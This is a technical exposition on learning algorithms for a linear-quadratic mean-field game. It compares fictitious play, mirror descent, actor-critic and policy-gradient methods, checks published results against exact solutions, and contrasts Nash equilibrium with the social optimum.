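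The policy from the continuous formula, rounded to whole numbers, may therefore be exploitable on the grid. Its exploitability should be small with finely spaced shocks, but with whole-number shocks a player can gain a lot by deviating, as the example of the last decision shows. An algorithm that finds the exact equilibrium of the grid game will likewise not reproduce the continuous formula, and a long-run population variance of exactly 3.65 would suggest a mistake.

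Such differences are hard to see in a plot. Variances of 3.65 and 4.30 correspond to standard deviations of 1.91 and 2.07 cells, so the two curves look almost the same on a grid of 100 cells. Perrin and colleagues report that the learned distributions approximate the exact solution, but their comparison can rule out only large errors, not errors of this size.

### Which answer to use for which check

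The table below lists what one can check in the game with Perrin and colleagues' parameters. The variances are long-run values without common noise, and the expected costs are for a population that starts at its average. The grid figures assume finely spaced shocks.

| Quantity | Right reference answer | Expected result | Error it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain | Discrete-time solution for players many cells from the average, grid equilibrium for those close to it | 0.219 early in the game, 0.827 at the last decision | A gain that stays constant and so ignores the terminal penalty |
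| Population average | Starting average, which is the same in all three solutions if the start is symmetric | No movement without common noise | A shared drift, which exploitability barely registers |
| Variance | Grid equilibrium | About 4.3 (discrete-time solution 3.93, continuous formula 3.65) | Shocks of the wrong size, a missing pull, or rounding that removes small drifts |
| Value | Grid equilibrium | A cost of about 5 (discrete-time solution 4.53, continuous formula 4.24) | Running rewards not multiplied by Δ, or a missing terminal penalty |
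| Response to common noise | Discrete-time solution | With ρ = 0.5, the average moves by 0.47 cells per unit of ξ and the gains do not change | Players who measure their gap from the starting average instead of the current one |
| Exploitability | Exact best response on the same grid | 0 at the grid equilibrium, roughly 0.8 for never acting | Any profitable deviation by a single player, though not its cause |

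## Fictitious play, Q-learning and deep learning on the grid game

The first algorithm researchers ran on the grid game was fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past population behaviour. Perrin and colleagues found it approached the right population at a steady rate. Their convergence theorem does not cover this game, but a short calculation explains the result.

### One round of fictitious play

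The algorithm starts with some policy and the population it produces. Each round then has four steps:

1. Average the populations of all earlier rounds, including the starting one, and hold this average fixed.
2. Find a best response to it.
3. Compute the population that results when everyone uses this best response.
4. Add that population to the average.

After j rounds, every policy so far has a weight of 1/(j + 1), including the starting policy. (The update formula printed in the paper gives the starting policy no weight after the first round, but the algorithm listing includes it.)

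The output is an average policy that should reproduce the average population. Averaging the action probabilities directly would not do this, because some policies bring more players to a given state than others. Perrin and colleagues therefore weight each policy by the share of its players in that state:

π̄ₙ(a | x) = Σ μₙⁱ(x) πₙⁱ(a | x) / Σ μₙⁱ(x), summed over all rounds i.

Suppose 30 per cent of players are in a given state under the starting policy and 10 per cent under the first best response. Players in that state then follow the starting policy three times out of four. The formula is exact if the population does not affect how players move. In the test game the population does affect movement, through the pull K(m − x), but the formula still holds if the population has the same average in every round, because the pull is then the same in every round.

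With the rules of the game to hand, backward induction finds the best response exactly. Without them, Perrin and colleagues used Q-learning. The learner plays the game many times against the fixed population and keeps a table of estimates. After each move from x to x′ under action a, it updates one entry:

Qₙ(x, a) ← 0.9 Qₙ(x, a) + 0.1 [ reward + max Qₙ₊₁(x′, b) ].

The learning rate, which is the weight on the new sample, is 0.1. The learner takes a random action 20 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. All estimates start at zero and no reward in this game is positive, so untried actions look better than tried ones and the learner soon tries them all.

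With a fixed learning rate, the estimates never settle. If the samples are independent, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 23 per cent of that of a single sample. For a player at the average at the last decision, the final penalty has a standard deviation of 0.64, so the estimate fluctuates by about 0.15. The cost of action 1 is only about 0.05 higher than that of action 0, so the learner will often choose the wrong one. Fictitious play does not remove these mistakes, because the average policy takes each wrong action as often, on average, as the policies that make it up.

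### What Perrin and colleagues found

The population started in two bell shapes. With both backward induction and Q-learning, these merged into one around the average, as in the exact solution. Exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/t with backward induction, where t is the number of rounds, and more slowly with Q-learning.

In the experiment with common noise (ρ = 0.5), policies could depend on the full history of common shocks. The two groups again merged, and the merged population moved with the shocks. Exploitability again fell at about 1/t when the algorithm used the model, and more slowly when it did not.

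Such policies become very large in longer games. Even if the common shock could take only two values, 30 steps would give about a billion sequences.

Perrin and colleagues compared the learned populations with the closed-form solution only in plots, so their numerical evidence is the exploitability curve.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns an idealised version of fictitious play in which the rounds form a continuous time t. It states that exploitability φ satisfies

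dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t,

so φ(t) is at most φ(1)/t. For separate rounds, as in the experiments, Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a rate, and it is the slower 1/√t.

The proof assumes that the crowd affects neither players' movements nor the cost of their actions, and that the reward is Lasry-Lions monotone. The test game meets none of these conditions. With K and q set to zero, only monotonicity fails, and the proof still shows what goes wrong. Before using monotonicity, it arrives at

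dφ/dt = −φ/t + tS,

where S measures how the changing crowd affects rewards. Monotonicity guarantees that S is never positive. For the test game with K = q = 0, it works out to

S = κΔ Σ (dmₙ/dt)² + c (dm_N/dt)²,

where the sum covers the steps before the last and dmₙ/dt is the rate at which the average at step n changes from round to round. So S is positive whenever learning is still changing the path of the average, and this slows convergence. If the path does not change, S is zero and exploitability is exactly φ(1)/t.

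### Why the method works anyway

The path of the average often does not change. In the discrete-time game on the real line, without edges or rounding, suppose the starting policy chooses each action as often as its opposite, as the uniform policy and the policy of never acting both do. The players' actions then cancel in the average, as does the pull, so the average stays where it started.

The average is also constant in equilibrium, so the first best response is already the equilibrium policy. This policy keeps the average constant, so every later round produces the same policy.

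After j rounds, the average policy is a mixture of the starting policy, with weight 1/(j + 1), and the equilibrium policy, with the remaining weight. Since both face the same path of the average, the expected cost is the same mixture of their costs. If φ₀ is the exploitability of the starting policy, the exploitability after j rounds is exactly

φ₀ / (j + 1).

This is the observed rate. The algorithm finds the equilibrium in the first round, and the remaining rounds only reduce the starting policy's weight in the average. Keeping the latest best response instead of the average would give zero exploitability after one round. With common noise, the same argument applies to each sequence of shocks.

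The starting policy therefore matters a lot. With 75 actions from −37 to 37, the uniform policy loses about 23 per step to the effort penalty alone. If all players start at the average, its exploitability is about 730, compared with 0.77 for never acting.

| Rounds | Exploitability, starting from never acting | Exploitability, starting from uniform actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 730 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 66 |
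| 100 | 0.008 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.73 |

Fictitious play starting from a uniform policy takes almost 950 rounds before its average policy is as good as doing nothing. Perrin and colleagues do not state which policy they started from, so readers cannot tell from the fall in their curve alone how close they got to equilibrium.

The slow dilution comes from mixing policies. If the actions are averaged instead, the excess cost shrinks with the square of the starting policy's weight, because costs are quadratic and movements are linear, so exploitability falls as φ₀/(j + 1)². *Learning controls in mean field games* (2026) analyses a version of fictitious play that averages actions this way. Its argument uses convex costs, which the test game has.

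On the actual grid, edges and the rounding of halves can move the average slightly, so the result is approximate.

### A biased start

If the starting policy pushes players more to one side than the other, the average moves and the algorithm has something to learn. The calculation is simplest without the pull, so we set K = 0, keep the other constants and a horizon of 3, and work in continuous time.

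Suppose the starting policy moves the average from 0 to 3 at a constant speed, whereas in equilibrium the average would stay at 0. A player who expects the crowd to leave wants to go with it, so the best responders end up at an average of 2.4, and the first round corrects little of the error.

Later rounds do little better. For the longest-lasting kind of drift, each best response reproduces about 82 per cent of the drift in the average it responds to. Fictitious play adds this response to the old average with a weight that shrinks each round, so about 69 per cent of the drift is left after 10 rounds, 47 per cent after 100 and 31 per cent after 1,000. Exploitability depends on the square of the drift, so in the long run it falls only like 1/t^0.36.

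Averaging causes most of this delay. If players responded only to the latest population, each round would multiply the drift by 0.82, and less than 1 per cent of it would be left after 24 rounds. Averaging protects against swings like those in the game with places A and B, where players avoid the crowd. When players follow the crowd, these swings don't occur, and averaging only makes errors from earlier rounds last longer.

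The pull reduces the problem. With K = 1, the dynamics already carry each player along with the crowd, so players put less effort into following it. If all players then adopt the same best response, their average ends at about 1.6 instead of 2.4.

A biased start is thus a simple way to make the game a harder test. Magnino and colleagues also saw fictitious play converge without monotonicity in their tests on stationary games, so the test game is not the only one where it performs better than the theorems guarantee.

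### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent avoids computing best responses. In each round it takes the current policy, computes the population that this policy produces, and evaluates the policy against that population. The resulting Q values say how much a player earns by taking each action once and then returning to the current policy. The algorithm adds them to a running total for each action, and the next policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

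exp( total / τ ).

The constant τ controls how gradually the policy changes. With a large τ, even an action with a much better total is only slightly more likely than the others.

In the test game, a symmetric start again keeps the average constant, so the algorithm only has to solve one player's control problem. After k rounds, the totals are roughly k times the equilibrium Q values, which are quadratic in the action. The policy therefore chooses actions from an approximately normal distribution around the best one, with a variance proportional to τ/k. This randomness adds τ/(2k) to exploitability per step, or 15τ/k over 30 steps. Exploitability again falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, but it is now also proportional to τ. On a grid, the decline becomes much faster once the policy has almost settled on a single whole-number action.

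A neural network cannot store the totals in a table, and adding up the outputs of all earlier networks would be slow. In *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise*, Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) instead train one network on the latest Q values plus τ times the logarithm of the previous policy. This gives the same result as adding up the outputs, because the previous policy already contains the earlier totals.

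They compared their method with fictitious play on several games, including the linear-quadratic one, which they call "considerably easier" than the rest. On the version of that game without common noise, fictitious play converged faster than their method. They attribute this to the cautious updates of mirror descent, and a variant with a smaller coefficient was faster, though still slower than fictitious play. This fits the estimate of 15τ/k, since cautious updates only slow convergence in a game where the first best response is already right.

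### Minimising exploitability directly

The optimisation approach of *MF-OMO* applies to finite mean-field games in general. MFGLib includes both the MF-OMO algorithm and the linear-quadratic game, but in their paper on the library, Guo and colleagues demonstrate tuning on a mean-field version of rock-paper-scissors instead.

The formula for exploitability in continuous time suggests that the test game suits this approach. Suppose everyone uses a constant gain g in a long game, and write g* for the equilibrium gain. Exploitability per unit of time is then proportional to

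(g − g*)² / (K + g).

For gains that keep the population together (g > −K), the slope of exploitability is zero only at its minimum, g*, so a method that adjusts the gain downhill cannot get stuck at a wrong value. The difficulty is with shared drifts, which exploitability penalises so lightly that its slope there is very small.

### Deep learning on modified versions

Three recent papers apply deep learning to modified versions of the game: the paper by Wu and colleagues, *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026), and *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games* (Magnino, Shao and colleagues, 2025). None reports a numerical comparison with a closed-form solution.

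| | States and actions | Main change to the game | How they judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 41 or 101 states, 7 actions, 30 steps | No pull in the stated dynamics, several starting distributions | Exploitability, and plots beside a model-based solution |
| Wibault and colleagues | 100 states, 7 actions, 30 steps | No pull, players see only their own state and the population's average | Exploitability against a fully informed deviator, 10 runs |
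| Magnino, Shao and colleagues | Continuous states and actions, 20 steps | A fixed target that players want to reach | Approximate exploitability, 4 runs |

**Policies that see the population.** Wu and colleagues wanted a single policy that works from any starting distribution. Their networks receive the whole population distribution as an input, along with the player's state and the time. They trained these population-aware policies on several starting distributions and tested them on others, next to ordinary policies that see only state and time. On the exploration and beach-bar games, their population-aware version of mirror descent had the lowest exploitability. On the linear-quadratic game the order was reversed:

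| Method | Sees the population? | Test exploitability after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | No | 0 |
| Mirror descent, two variants | No | 0 |
| Fictitious play | Yes | 22.78 |
| Mirror descent | Yes | 8.20 |

A policy of never acting would have an exploitability of about 109 in this version, if there is no pull and all players start at the average. The exploitabilities of the population-aware policies are about 21 and 8 per cent of that.

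The zeros are surprising at first. Without common noise, the equilibrium policy depends on the starting distribution only through its average. If two starting averages differ, a player standing between them should go left in one case and right in the other, but a policy that does not take the population as input cannot do both. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving is so small that these policies bring everyone to one fixed place from any start. Another possibility is that the test distributions had nearly the same average, in which case one policy suits them all.

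A third possibility is that the experiments included a pull toward the average, since the paper lists K = 1 among its parameters even though its dynamics contain no pull. With steps of length 1, a pull of that strength would move every player to the average in a single step. Never acting would then be the equilibrium wherever the players start, and a policy would not need to see the population. Whatever the reason, this version does not test what the population-aware policies were designed to do, and their extra input, a full histogram, only added a source of error.

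Wibault and colleagues study players who see the population's average but not the time, the common noise or the full distribution. Their method, RSPG, calculates the movements of individual players exactly and samples only the common noise, which makes training less noisy. A recurrent network lets the policy remember past averages. Because all players see the same averages, they share one memory, which keeps the computation small.

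RSPG had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in each of three games, and it converged about ten times as fast as methods that learn from samples alone. The methods without memory did badly on the linear-quadratic game, which Wibault and colleagues attribute to the lack of memory.

On an unbounded line, however, memory would hardly help. With their parameters, the discrete-time solution has a feedback gain of 0.52 for most of the game and 0.55 at the last decision. A player who sees the average and its own state could use 0.52 throughout and lose almost nothing, with or without common noise.

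The edges of the grid change this. In this version the common noise pushes everyone 5 cells per step in one direction for the first eight steps, and later pushes them back. The population starts spread evenly over 100 cells, so about 40 per cent of the players would end up against an edge if they did nothing. Players at the edge stop moving while the others are still carried along, so knowing the direction of the next push becomes useful. The advantage of memory in this experiment therefore probably comes more from the edges than from the linear-quadratic game itself.

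There is no proof that RSPG converges. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among several methods for which convergence means that training stopped changing the policy. This description is a little harsh, since exploitability tests for equilibrium. But Wibault and colleagues measure exploitability against a deviating player who sees everything, so even the best policy for partially informed players may have exploitability above zero.

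Magnino, Shao and colleagues use continuous states instead of a grid. Their algorithm, DEDA-FP, is a form of fictitious play. It uses deep reinforcement learning to find an approximate best response, a second network to imitate the average of all past policies, and a generative model to learn the population's distribution at each time.

Their linear-quadratic game has states from −1 to 1 and penalises the squared distance from a target at 0.6 five times as heavily as the squared distance from the average. The average now has to move, so a symmetric starting policy no longer makes the first best response exact. But the average has little influence on players. If it shifts by 0.6, a player's preferred state shifts by only 0.1. Fictitious play should therefore correct errors in the average quickly, and exploitability did fall to nearly zero within several rounds.

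The paper also reports that the learned policy is linear in the state, as one would expect in a linear-quadratic game, but with these parameters it should not be linear over the whole range. The penalty on effort is so small that, without a limit on actions, a player would close about 98 per cent of the distance to its preferred place in one step. Actions cannot exceed 0.1 in either direction, so apart from the last steps, the best policy is a steep line close to the preferred place and constant at the limit everywhere else. A policy that looks linear over the whole range would make many players move too little.

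Their theorem bounds exploitability by the errors of the three learned parts, with increasing weight on the errors of later best responses. If every best response has the same error, the bound grows with the number of rounds. The bound is useful only if the best responses keep getting more accurate, and the experiment does not report whether they did. Wider limits on states and actions would make the exact equilibrium linear, and one could then compare the learned gain with the solution of a Riccati equation.

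## Methods that learn the feedback rule directly

In a linear-quadratic game, the best action is a linear function of the player's own state. An algorithm that uses this fact does not need a table with 225,000 entries. In a long one-dimensional game it can search over just two numbers, the gain g and the intercept b in

a = b − gx.

In the test game, b is g times the population's average. Since a Riccati equation gives the exact coefficients, researchers can measure the error in each one, and for several algorithms they have proved how fast these errors shrink. Most of these proofs cover similar games but not the test game itself.

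### An actor-critic method, step by step

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Provably Finds Nash Equilibria of Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, study a game with the dynamics

x′ = Ax + Ba + Ām + d + noise,

where the prime marks the next step and the constant d pushes everyone the same way. Each player minimises the long-run average of Qx² + Ra² + Q̄m². No single player can influence the last term, so the crowd affects how players move but not where they want to be, which is always zero. Players in the test game want to be at the average, wherever it is.

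The algorithm has the usual inner loop for the best response and an outer loop that replaces m with the average this response produces.

In the inner loop, the player's cost splits into two parts. Let v be the long-run variance of the player's state, and x̄ and ā the long-run averages of its state and action. Apart from constants, the cost is

(Q + g²R)v + Qx̄² + Rā².

The variance depends on g but not on b. For any g, some b produces the best pair of x̄ and ā that the dynamics allow. The algorithm can therefore learn g first and b afterwards, and the best g is the same for every m.

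To learn g, the algorithm needs to know how costly it is to be away from x̄. With gain g, a player who starts one unit away pays an extra

P = (Q + g²R) / (1 − (A − Bg)²)

before the deviation dies out. The "actor" part of the algorithm then updates the gain by

g ← g − γ[ (R + B²P)g − ABP ],

where γ is the step size. The bracket is zero at the optimal gain. The algorithm does not know A, B or P, so a "critic" estimates R + B²P and ABP from observed states, actions and costs. It does this by fitting a quadratic function to the costs that follow each state and action. Players also add random noise to their actions. Without it, the action would be an exact function of the state, and the critic could not separate their effects. A similar loop then adjusts b.

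Consider an example with A = 0.5, Ā = 0.4 and B = Q = R = d = 1. If the critic is exact and γ = 1/(R + B²P), the gain goes from 0 to 0.286 and then to 0.2657, close to the optimum of 0.2656. In the outer loop, the best response to an average of m produces a new average of 0.4 + 0.16m. Starting from 0, the average goes to 0.4, 0.464 and 0.474, approaching the equilibrium of 0.476.

The outer loop converges here because each round multiplies the error in m by 0.16. For the general case, Fu and colleagues assume that an upper bound on this factor, L₀, is below 1. It has the form

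L₀ = L₁L₃ + L₂.

When m rises by one unit, L₂ bounds how far the long-run average moves if players keep their intercept, and L₁L₃ bounds the movement caused by their changing it. (The formula for the optimal gain in this assumption has a stray minus sign.) In the example, the two terms are 0.52 and 0.36. The effects have opposite signs, so the true factor is the difference, 0.16, but L₀ is the sum, 0.88. With Ā = 0.5, the sum is 1.11 and the theorem no longer applies, although the true factor is 0.2.

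When L₀ is below 1, the equilibrium is unique and the algorithm converges to it at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round. The inner loop's error tolerance must fall by at least about half each round. The theorem requires 57 rounds to reduce the error in m from 1 to 0.001 in the example, although four are enough with exact best responses.

The test game cannot satisfy an assumption of this kind, because every average is a stationary equilibrium when the game goes on forever. The outer loop returns the same m that it received, so the factor is exactly 1. Fu and colleagues say that their results carry over to costs that link a player's state to the average, as (m − x)² does, but no theorem that guarantees a unique stationary equilibrium can cover the test game. An algorithm of this type could still learn the gain, but later rounds would not correct an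 inner-loop error that shifted the average.

### Policy gradient in continuous time

Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Control/Game*, use the same two loops, but their algorithm knows the model. It can therefore compute the slope of the cost exactly. In one dimension the slope is 2(Rg − BP)v, where P now comes from the continuous-time equation. Wang and colleagues prove that the cost is "gradient dominated":

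J(g) − J(g*) ≤ C · (slope at g)²,

for some constant C. The slope can then be small only where the cost is close to its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a bad gain. With a small enough step size, each step removes at least a fixed share of the excess cost.

The players also prefer to be at zero, but the crowd's average state and average action both affect how they move. The simulation has three state variables and one action, and L₀ is 0.631. It ran ten outer rounds with 20 gradient steps in each, and the logarithm of the cost error fell roughly in a straight line, as the theorem predicts. Over ten rounds, even with perfect inner loops, the bound guarantees only a hundredfold reduction of the error in the average.

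This is an easy test of the outer loop. The game has no constant push like d, so the equilibrium average is zero and the algorithm only has to shrink its starting guess. The treatment of common noise is also incomplete, because common shocks move the average in this game but the policies that Wang and colleagues allow depend only on the player's own state. In the test game, players using such a policy would keep returning to the old average after a common shock had moved the population.

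### When the average changes over time

Both methods assume a constant average. This simplifies learning, because the best response to a moving average depends on where the crowd will be at every later time, and an algorithm that learns from samples only sees the past and the present. The solution in uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*, is to look for an equilibrium in which the average follows a linear rule,

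mₙ₊₁ = Fmₙ.

The current average then determines all later ones. A player can treat the pair (x, m) as its state and use the policy a = −g₁x − g₂m, which an ordinary actor-critic method can learn. If everyone adopts this policy, the average follows a new rule with F′ = A − B(g₁ + g₂), and the outer loop replaces F with F′. In one dimension, the algorithm learns three numbers: g₁, g₂ and F.

This game is closer to the test game because the players are penalized for their distance from the average and for effort, and have no preferred place. The crowd does not affect how they move, and without effort or shocks a player's state is multiplied by A at every step. Staying in place therefore takes effort unless A is 1 or the player is at zero. When A is above 1, the whole population can save effort by moving towards zero. With A = 1, this is the test game with K = q = 0 and an infinite horizon.

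The convergence proof needs the condition

|h| + s/(1 − |h|)² < 1.

Here h is the factor by which a player's own state shrinks per step under the optimal gain, and s measures how strongly players react to the crowd's future positions. When A = 1, the second term equals 1, so the condition fails for every choice of costs. As before, this happens because the equilibrium has F = 1, while the proof requires an average that shrinks to zero.

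Under the condition, the outer loop converges at a linear rate in the number of rounds, but each round takes a lot of data. The number of observations that the theorem requires for each critic estimate grows with the tenth power of the accuracy, so halving the final error multiplies it by about 1,000. Each further round of the outer loop also multiplies it by about 1,000. This many observations is sufficient, but a real run might need far fewer. The theorem also covers finite populations. If N players use the learned policy, none can gain more by switching than an amount of order 1/√N plus a term for the learning error.

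The same four researchers, uz Zaman, Zhang and colleagues (2020), report the numerical experiment in a companion paper, *Approximate Equilibrium Computation for Discrete-Time Linear-Quadratic Mean-Field Games*. The experiment tests a model-based algorithm on a version of the game with discounted costs, so it does not show how the actor-critic method performs. The population starts at an average of 20, and A is 1.13, so without effort everyone would move 13 per cent further from zero per step. The published values imply a discount factor of 0.9. With that factor, the average in equilibrium shrinks by about 8 per cent per step and reaches 8.3 after ten steps.

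The algorithm began with the guess that the average would shrink by 40 per cent per step. In each round, it computed a best response to the current path and replaced that path with the one the response produced. It stored one more number of the path each round and kept the original shrinkage rate beyond the stored part. The path met a tolerance of 0.005 after 40 rounds, while the convergence theorem would have required more than 100. With an average cost instead of a discounted one, these parameters would violate the condition for the actor-critic method, because the left-hand side of that condition would be about 1.3.

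The experiment also ran the learned policies in finite populations of up to 10,000 players. The cost per player fell as the population grew and as the tolerance became stricter. This is weaker evidence than exploitability would be, because a lower cost for everyone does not mean that a single player would gain less by deviating.

### Common noise as exploration

The methods so far rely on an outer loop that contracts. Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021), in *Exploration Noise for Learning Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, consider games where it may not. A single player still faces linear dynamics and quadratic costs, but the place where it wants to be can depend on the average in a nonlinear way. In their main example, time runs from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0, and each player minimises the expected value of

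½(X₁ + G(m₁))² + ½∫ a² dt,

so it wants to end at −G(m₁). In the one-dimensional version, G(m) = cos(ωm). The best compromise between effort and the final penalty is to go halfway, so an equilibrium without common noise requires m₁ = −½cos(ωm₁). Delarue and Vasileiadis show that it is unique for ω < 2. For ω = 8 there are three, with final averages of about −0.16, 0.27 and 0.45.

In one dimension, the game is a potential game, which means that there is a single function for the whole population whose minimisers are equilibria. Fictitious play is known to converge in such games. The two-dimensional version has

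G₁ = cos(ωm₁)cos(ωm₂), G₂ = sin(ωm₁)sin(ωm₂),

where the subscripts now denote coordinates. It has no potential and is not Lasry-Lions monotone, so neither of the usual convergence arguments applies.

Delarue and Vasileiadis add common noise of size δ, which makes the equilibrium unique because the population's average now spreads over many paths and cannot settle on one of several separate solutions. They also change the algorithm. The best response has the form a = −ηx − h, where η comes from a Riccati equation that does not involve the population. The intercept h depends on the population's future path, which in turn depends on h, so in ordinary fictitious play an error in one can feed back into the other.

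Their "tilted" fictitious play breaks this loop by giving everyone an extra push equal to the intercept from the previous round, hₙ. In round n + 1, a player moves by

dX = −(ηX + hₙ₊₁ − hₙ) dt + σ dB + δ dW,

where B is the player's own noise and W the common noise. If we average this equation over all rounds, the intercepts cancel in successive pairs and only the last one remains, divided by the number of rounds. The averaged path of the population therefore approaches one that follows dm = −ηm dt + δ dW, which does not depend on h. Since the algorithm no longer has to search for the population's path, it only has to learn the right intercept along it.

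The push changes the game, but one can also treat it as part of the common noise. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result on random processes, provides weights for the noise paths that give the shifted noise the same distribution as the original. With these weights, the algorithm solves the game with ordinary common noise. Without common noise there is only one path, so no weights could correct for the push. As δ shrinks, the weights become more extreme, so the error after n rounds is at most C/(nδ), a bound that grows for smaller δ.

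If the original game has no common noise, the players have to create it by adding the same random amounts to their actions, which requires some coordination because they must all receive the same random signal. Fu and colleagues also add noise to actions, but each player draws it independently, so it averages out in a large population.

The added noise costs accuracy. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is only an approximate one of the original game, and a player could gain up to an amount proportional to δ by deviating. On a computer, the noise also has to change in p discrete steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total a player could gain is at most

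δ + (1/δ)(1/n + 1/√p).

A larger δ speeds up learning but distorts the game more. The best δ is roughly √(1/n + 1/√p). With this δ, halving the error takes four times as many rounds and sixteen times as many time steps.

In the two-dimensional experiments, tilted fictitious play converged well for a fixed δ, and its results matched those of a solver given all the costs. Standard fictitious play without common noise sometimes failed to converge. In a one-dimensional game with several equilibria, the tilted version with a small δ approached the equilibrium that earlier theory predicts for vanishing noise. The standard version also converged, but could reach a different equilibrium. The implementation learned η as a function of time and h as a combination of polynomials in the average. It used automatic differentiation of the known cost function, so the experiments do not show that the method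 works from observed costs alone.

Delarue and Vasileiadis prove convergence only for the tilted version. They could not prove it for standard fictitious play with common noise unless the game is monotone or has a potential. Their theorems also require bounded functions of the average, which excludes the test game because the preferred place there is the average itself, which is unbounded. The test game would be a poor test of this method anyway, since standard fictitious play already finds its one equilibrium and added noise could only make the result less accurate.

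### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the policy-gradient proofs above concern a constant gain, whereas the gain in the test game more than quadruples before the end. *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games* (2025) allows policies that change over time. It also uses a function called a graphon to let players differ in how strongly they affect each other. The algorithm learns the slope of the policy and then its intercept, much like the inner loop of Fu and colleagues, and converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate. The main difficulty in the proof is showing that the slopes stay bounded during learning, so that one rate holds for all players. The test game does not need a graphon because it has only one type of player.

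*Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies policy gradient to the social optimum instead of the equilibrium. Its policies have one gain for a player's gap from the average and another for the average. For a two-dimensional example, the paper reports the errors in both gains and the excess cost. Experiments on the test game could use the same measures.

Common noise is instead an obstacle in *Learning controls in mean field games*, which proves convergence for fictitious play and related gradient methods. Without common noise, the players' controls converge in a strong sense under mild extra conditions, but with it the main theorem is much weaker. The proof assumes Lasry-Lions monotonicity and convex costs, and the paper leaves open whether displacement monotonicity would be enough. The test game's costs satisfy displacement monotonicity but not the Lasry-Lions condition, so a positive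 answer could bring the game, at least without its pull and cross term, closer to being covered by a general convergence theorem.

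## Telling an equilibrium from a social optimum

When all players choose for themselves, they can end up worse off than if a planner had chosen for them. The planner looks for the social optimum, the policy that gives the best average result when everyone adopts it. Finding this policy is called mean-field control. The planner maximises J(π; D(π)), so the population changes with the policy, while a player looking for a best response treats the population as fixed.

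The two solutions differ in the example with places A and B. In equilibrium, a quarter of A's players switch, the split is 60–40 and the average loss is 0.56. One more player would gain nothing by switching, because the lower crowding in B reduces the player's loss by 0.2 and the switch itself adds 0.2. But that player's switch would also reduce crowding for the 60 per cent in A and increase it for only the 40 per cent in B. A planner takes this effect into account and moves a few more people, until the split is 55–45 and the average loss is 0.555. Players from A then lose 0.65 if they switch and 0.55 if they stay, so the players whom the planner moves would do better by staying. The social optimum therefore has an exploitability of 0.025.

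### Why the test game has one answer to both problems

In the linear-quadratic test game, the equilibrium is also the social optimum. To see why, let ā be the average action of all players. The pull towards the average cancels out over the population, so the average moves at speed ā. Split each player's action into a = ā + b, where the individual part b averages to zero, as do the gaps y = m − x. The running cost, averaged over all players, is then

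½ā² + E[ ½b² − qby + (κ/2)y² ].

Apart from noise, each gap changes at the rate −Ky − b, which does not depend on the shared part ā. Moving the whole population together takes effort and brings no benefit, so the planner sets ā to zero. The planner then solves one player's problem with a fixed average, and the solution is the equilibrium policy b = (q + η)y. These actions average to zero, as required. Common noise does not change this result because it cancels out of the gaps.

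Carmona and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the maximum principle. They compare two ways of testing a policy, one in which a single bank deviates and one in which all banks deviate together. The second adds a term to the adjoint equation for the effect of a shift in the average on everyone's costs. When the average rises, banks above it are closer to it and banks below it are further away. Since costs depend only on the distance to the average, these effects cancel and the extra term is zero. They note that the two solutions can differ in other linear-quadratic models.

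The game therefore can't show which of the two problems an algorithm has solved. Suppose a programming error makes the whole population follow the deviating player when the code computes a best response. The code then solves the planner's problem, but on this game it would still find the right policy, with zero exploitability.

With finitely many players, the equilibrium and the social optimum differ slightly. The split into ā and b works for any number of players, so the mean-field formula gives the planner's exact feedback gain at every population size. For selfish players the formula is only approximate, and in the worked example ten players in equilibrium use a gain about 9 per cent lower. This is because a player who returns to the average also moves the average a little towards the others, and a selfish player ignores this benefit to them. The difference in cost is far too small to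 serve as a practical test.

### A family in which the two differ

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2020), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, use a linear-quadratic family that separates the two problems. Players move by dX = a dt + σ dW, with no pull, and minimise the expected value of

∫ e^(−βt) [ ½a² + c₁(X − c₂m)² + c₃(X − c₄)² + c₅m² ] dt

over an infinite horizon. The discount rate β makes later costs count for less. The four terms penalise effort, distance from c₂ times the average, distance from a fixed target c₄, and an average far from zero. No single player can influence the last term.

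Here m is the population's long-run average. In the game, a player joins a population that has already reached m, while the planner chooses the policy that determines m.

In both problems the solution has the form a = g(m − x), with the same gain

g = ½[ √(β² + 8(c₁ + c₃)) − β ].

Only the averages differ:

equilibrium: m = c₃c₄ / [ c₃ + c₁(1 − c₂) ]

social optimum: m = c₃c₄ / [ c₃ + c₁(1 − c₂)² + c₅ ].

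Both follow from finding the m at which a population has no reason to move. For a single player at the average, the slope of the running cost must be zero, so c₁(1 − c₂)m + c₃(m − c₄) = 0. The planner moves everyone by the same distance, which also moves the point c₂m that players want to be near, so 1 − c₂ appears squared in the planner's condition. The planner also has to count the c₅ term.

If c₂ = 1 and c₅ = 0, both formulas give m = c₄. Players then care only about their distance from the average and from a fixed point, so the effects of a shift in the average again cancel.

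Angiuli and colleagues set c₁ = 0.25, c₂ = 1.5, c₃ = 0.5, c₄ = 0.6, c₅ = 5, β = 1 and σ = 0.3. These values give:

| | Equilibrium | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gain g | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Long-run average m | 0.8 | 0.054 |
| Action of a player at 0 | 0.658 | 0.044 |
| Standard deviation of the population | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Average cost per unit of time | 3.32 | 0.22 |
| Exploitability | 0 | 0.047 |

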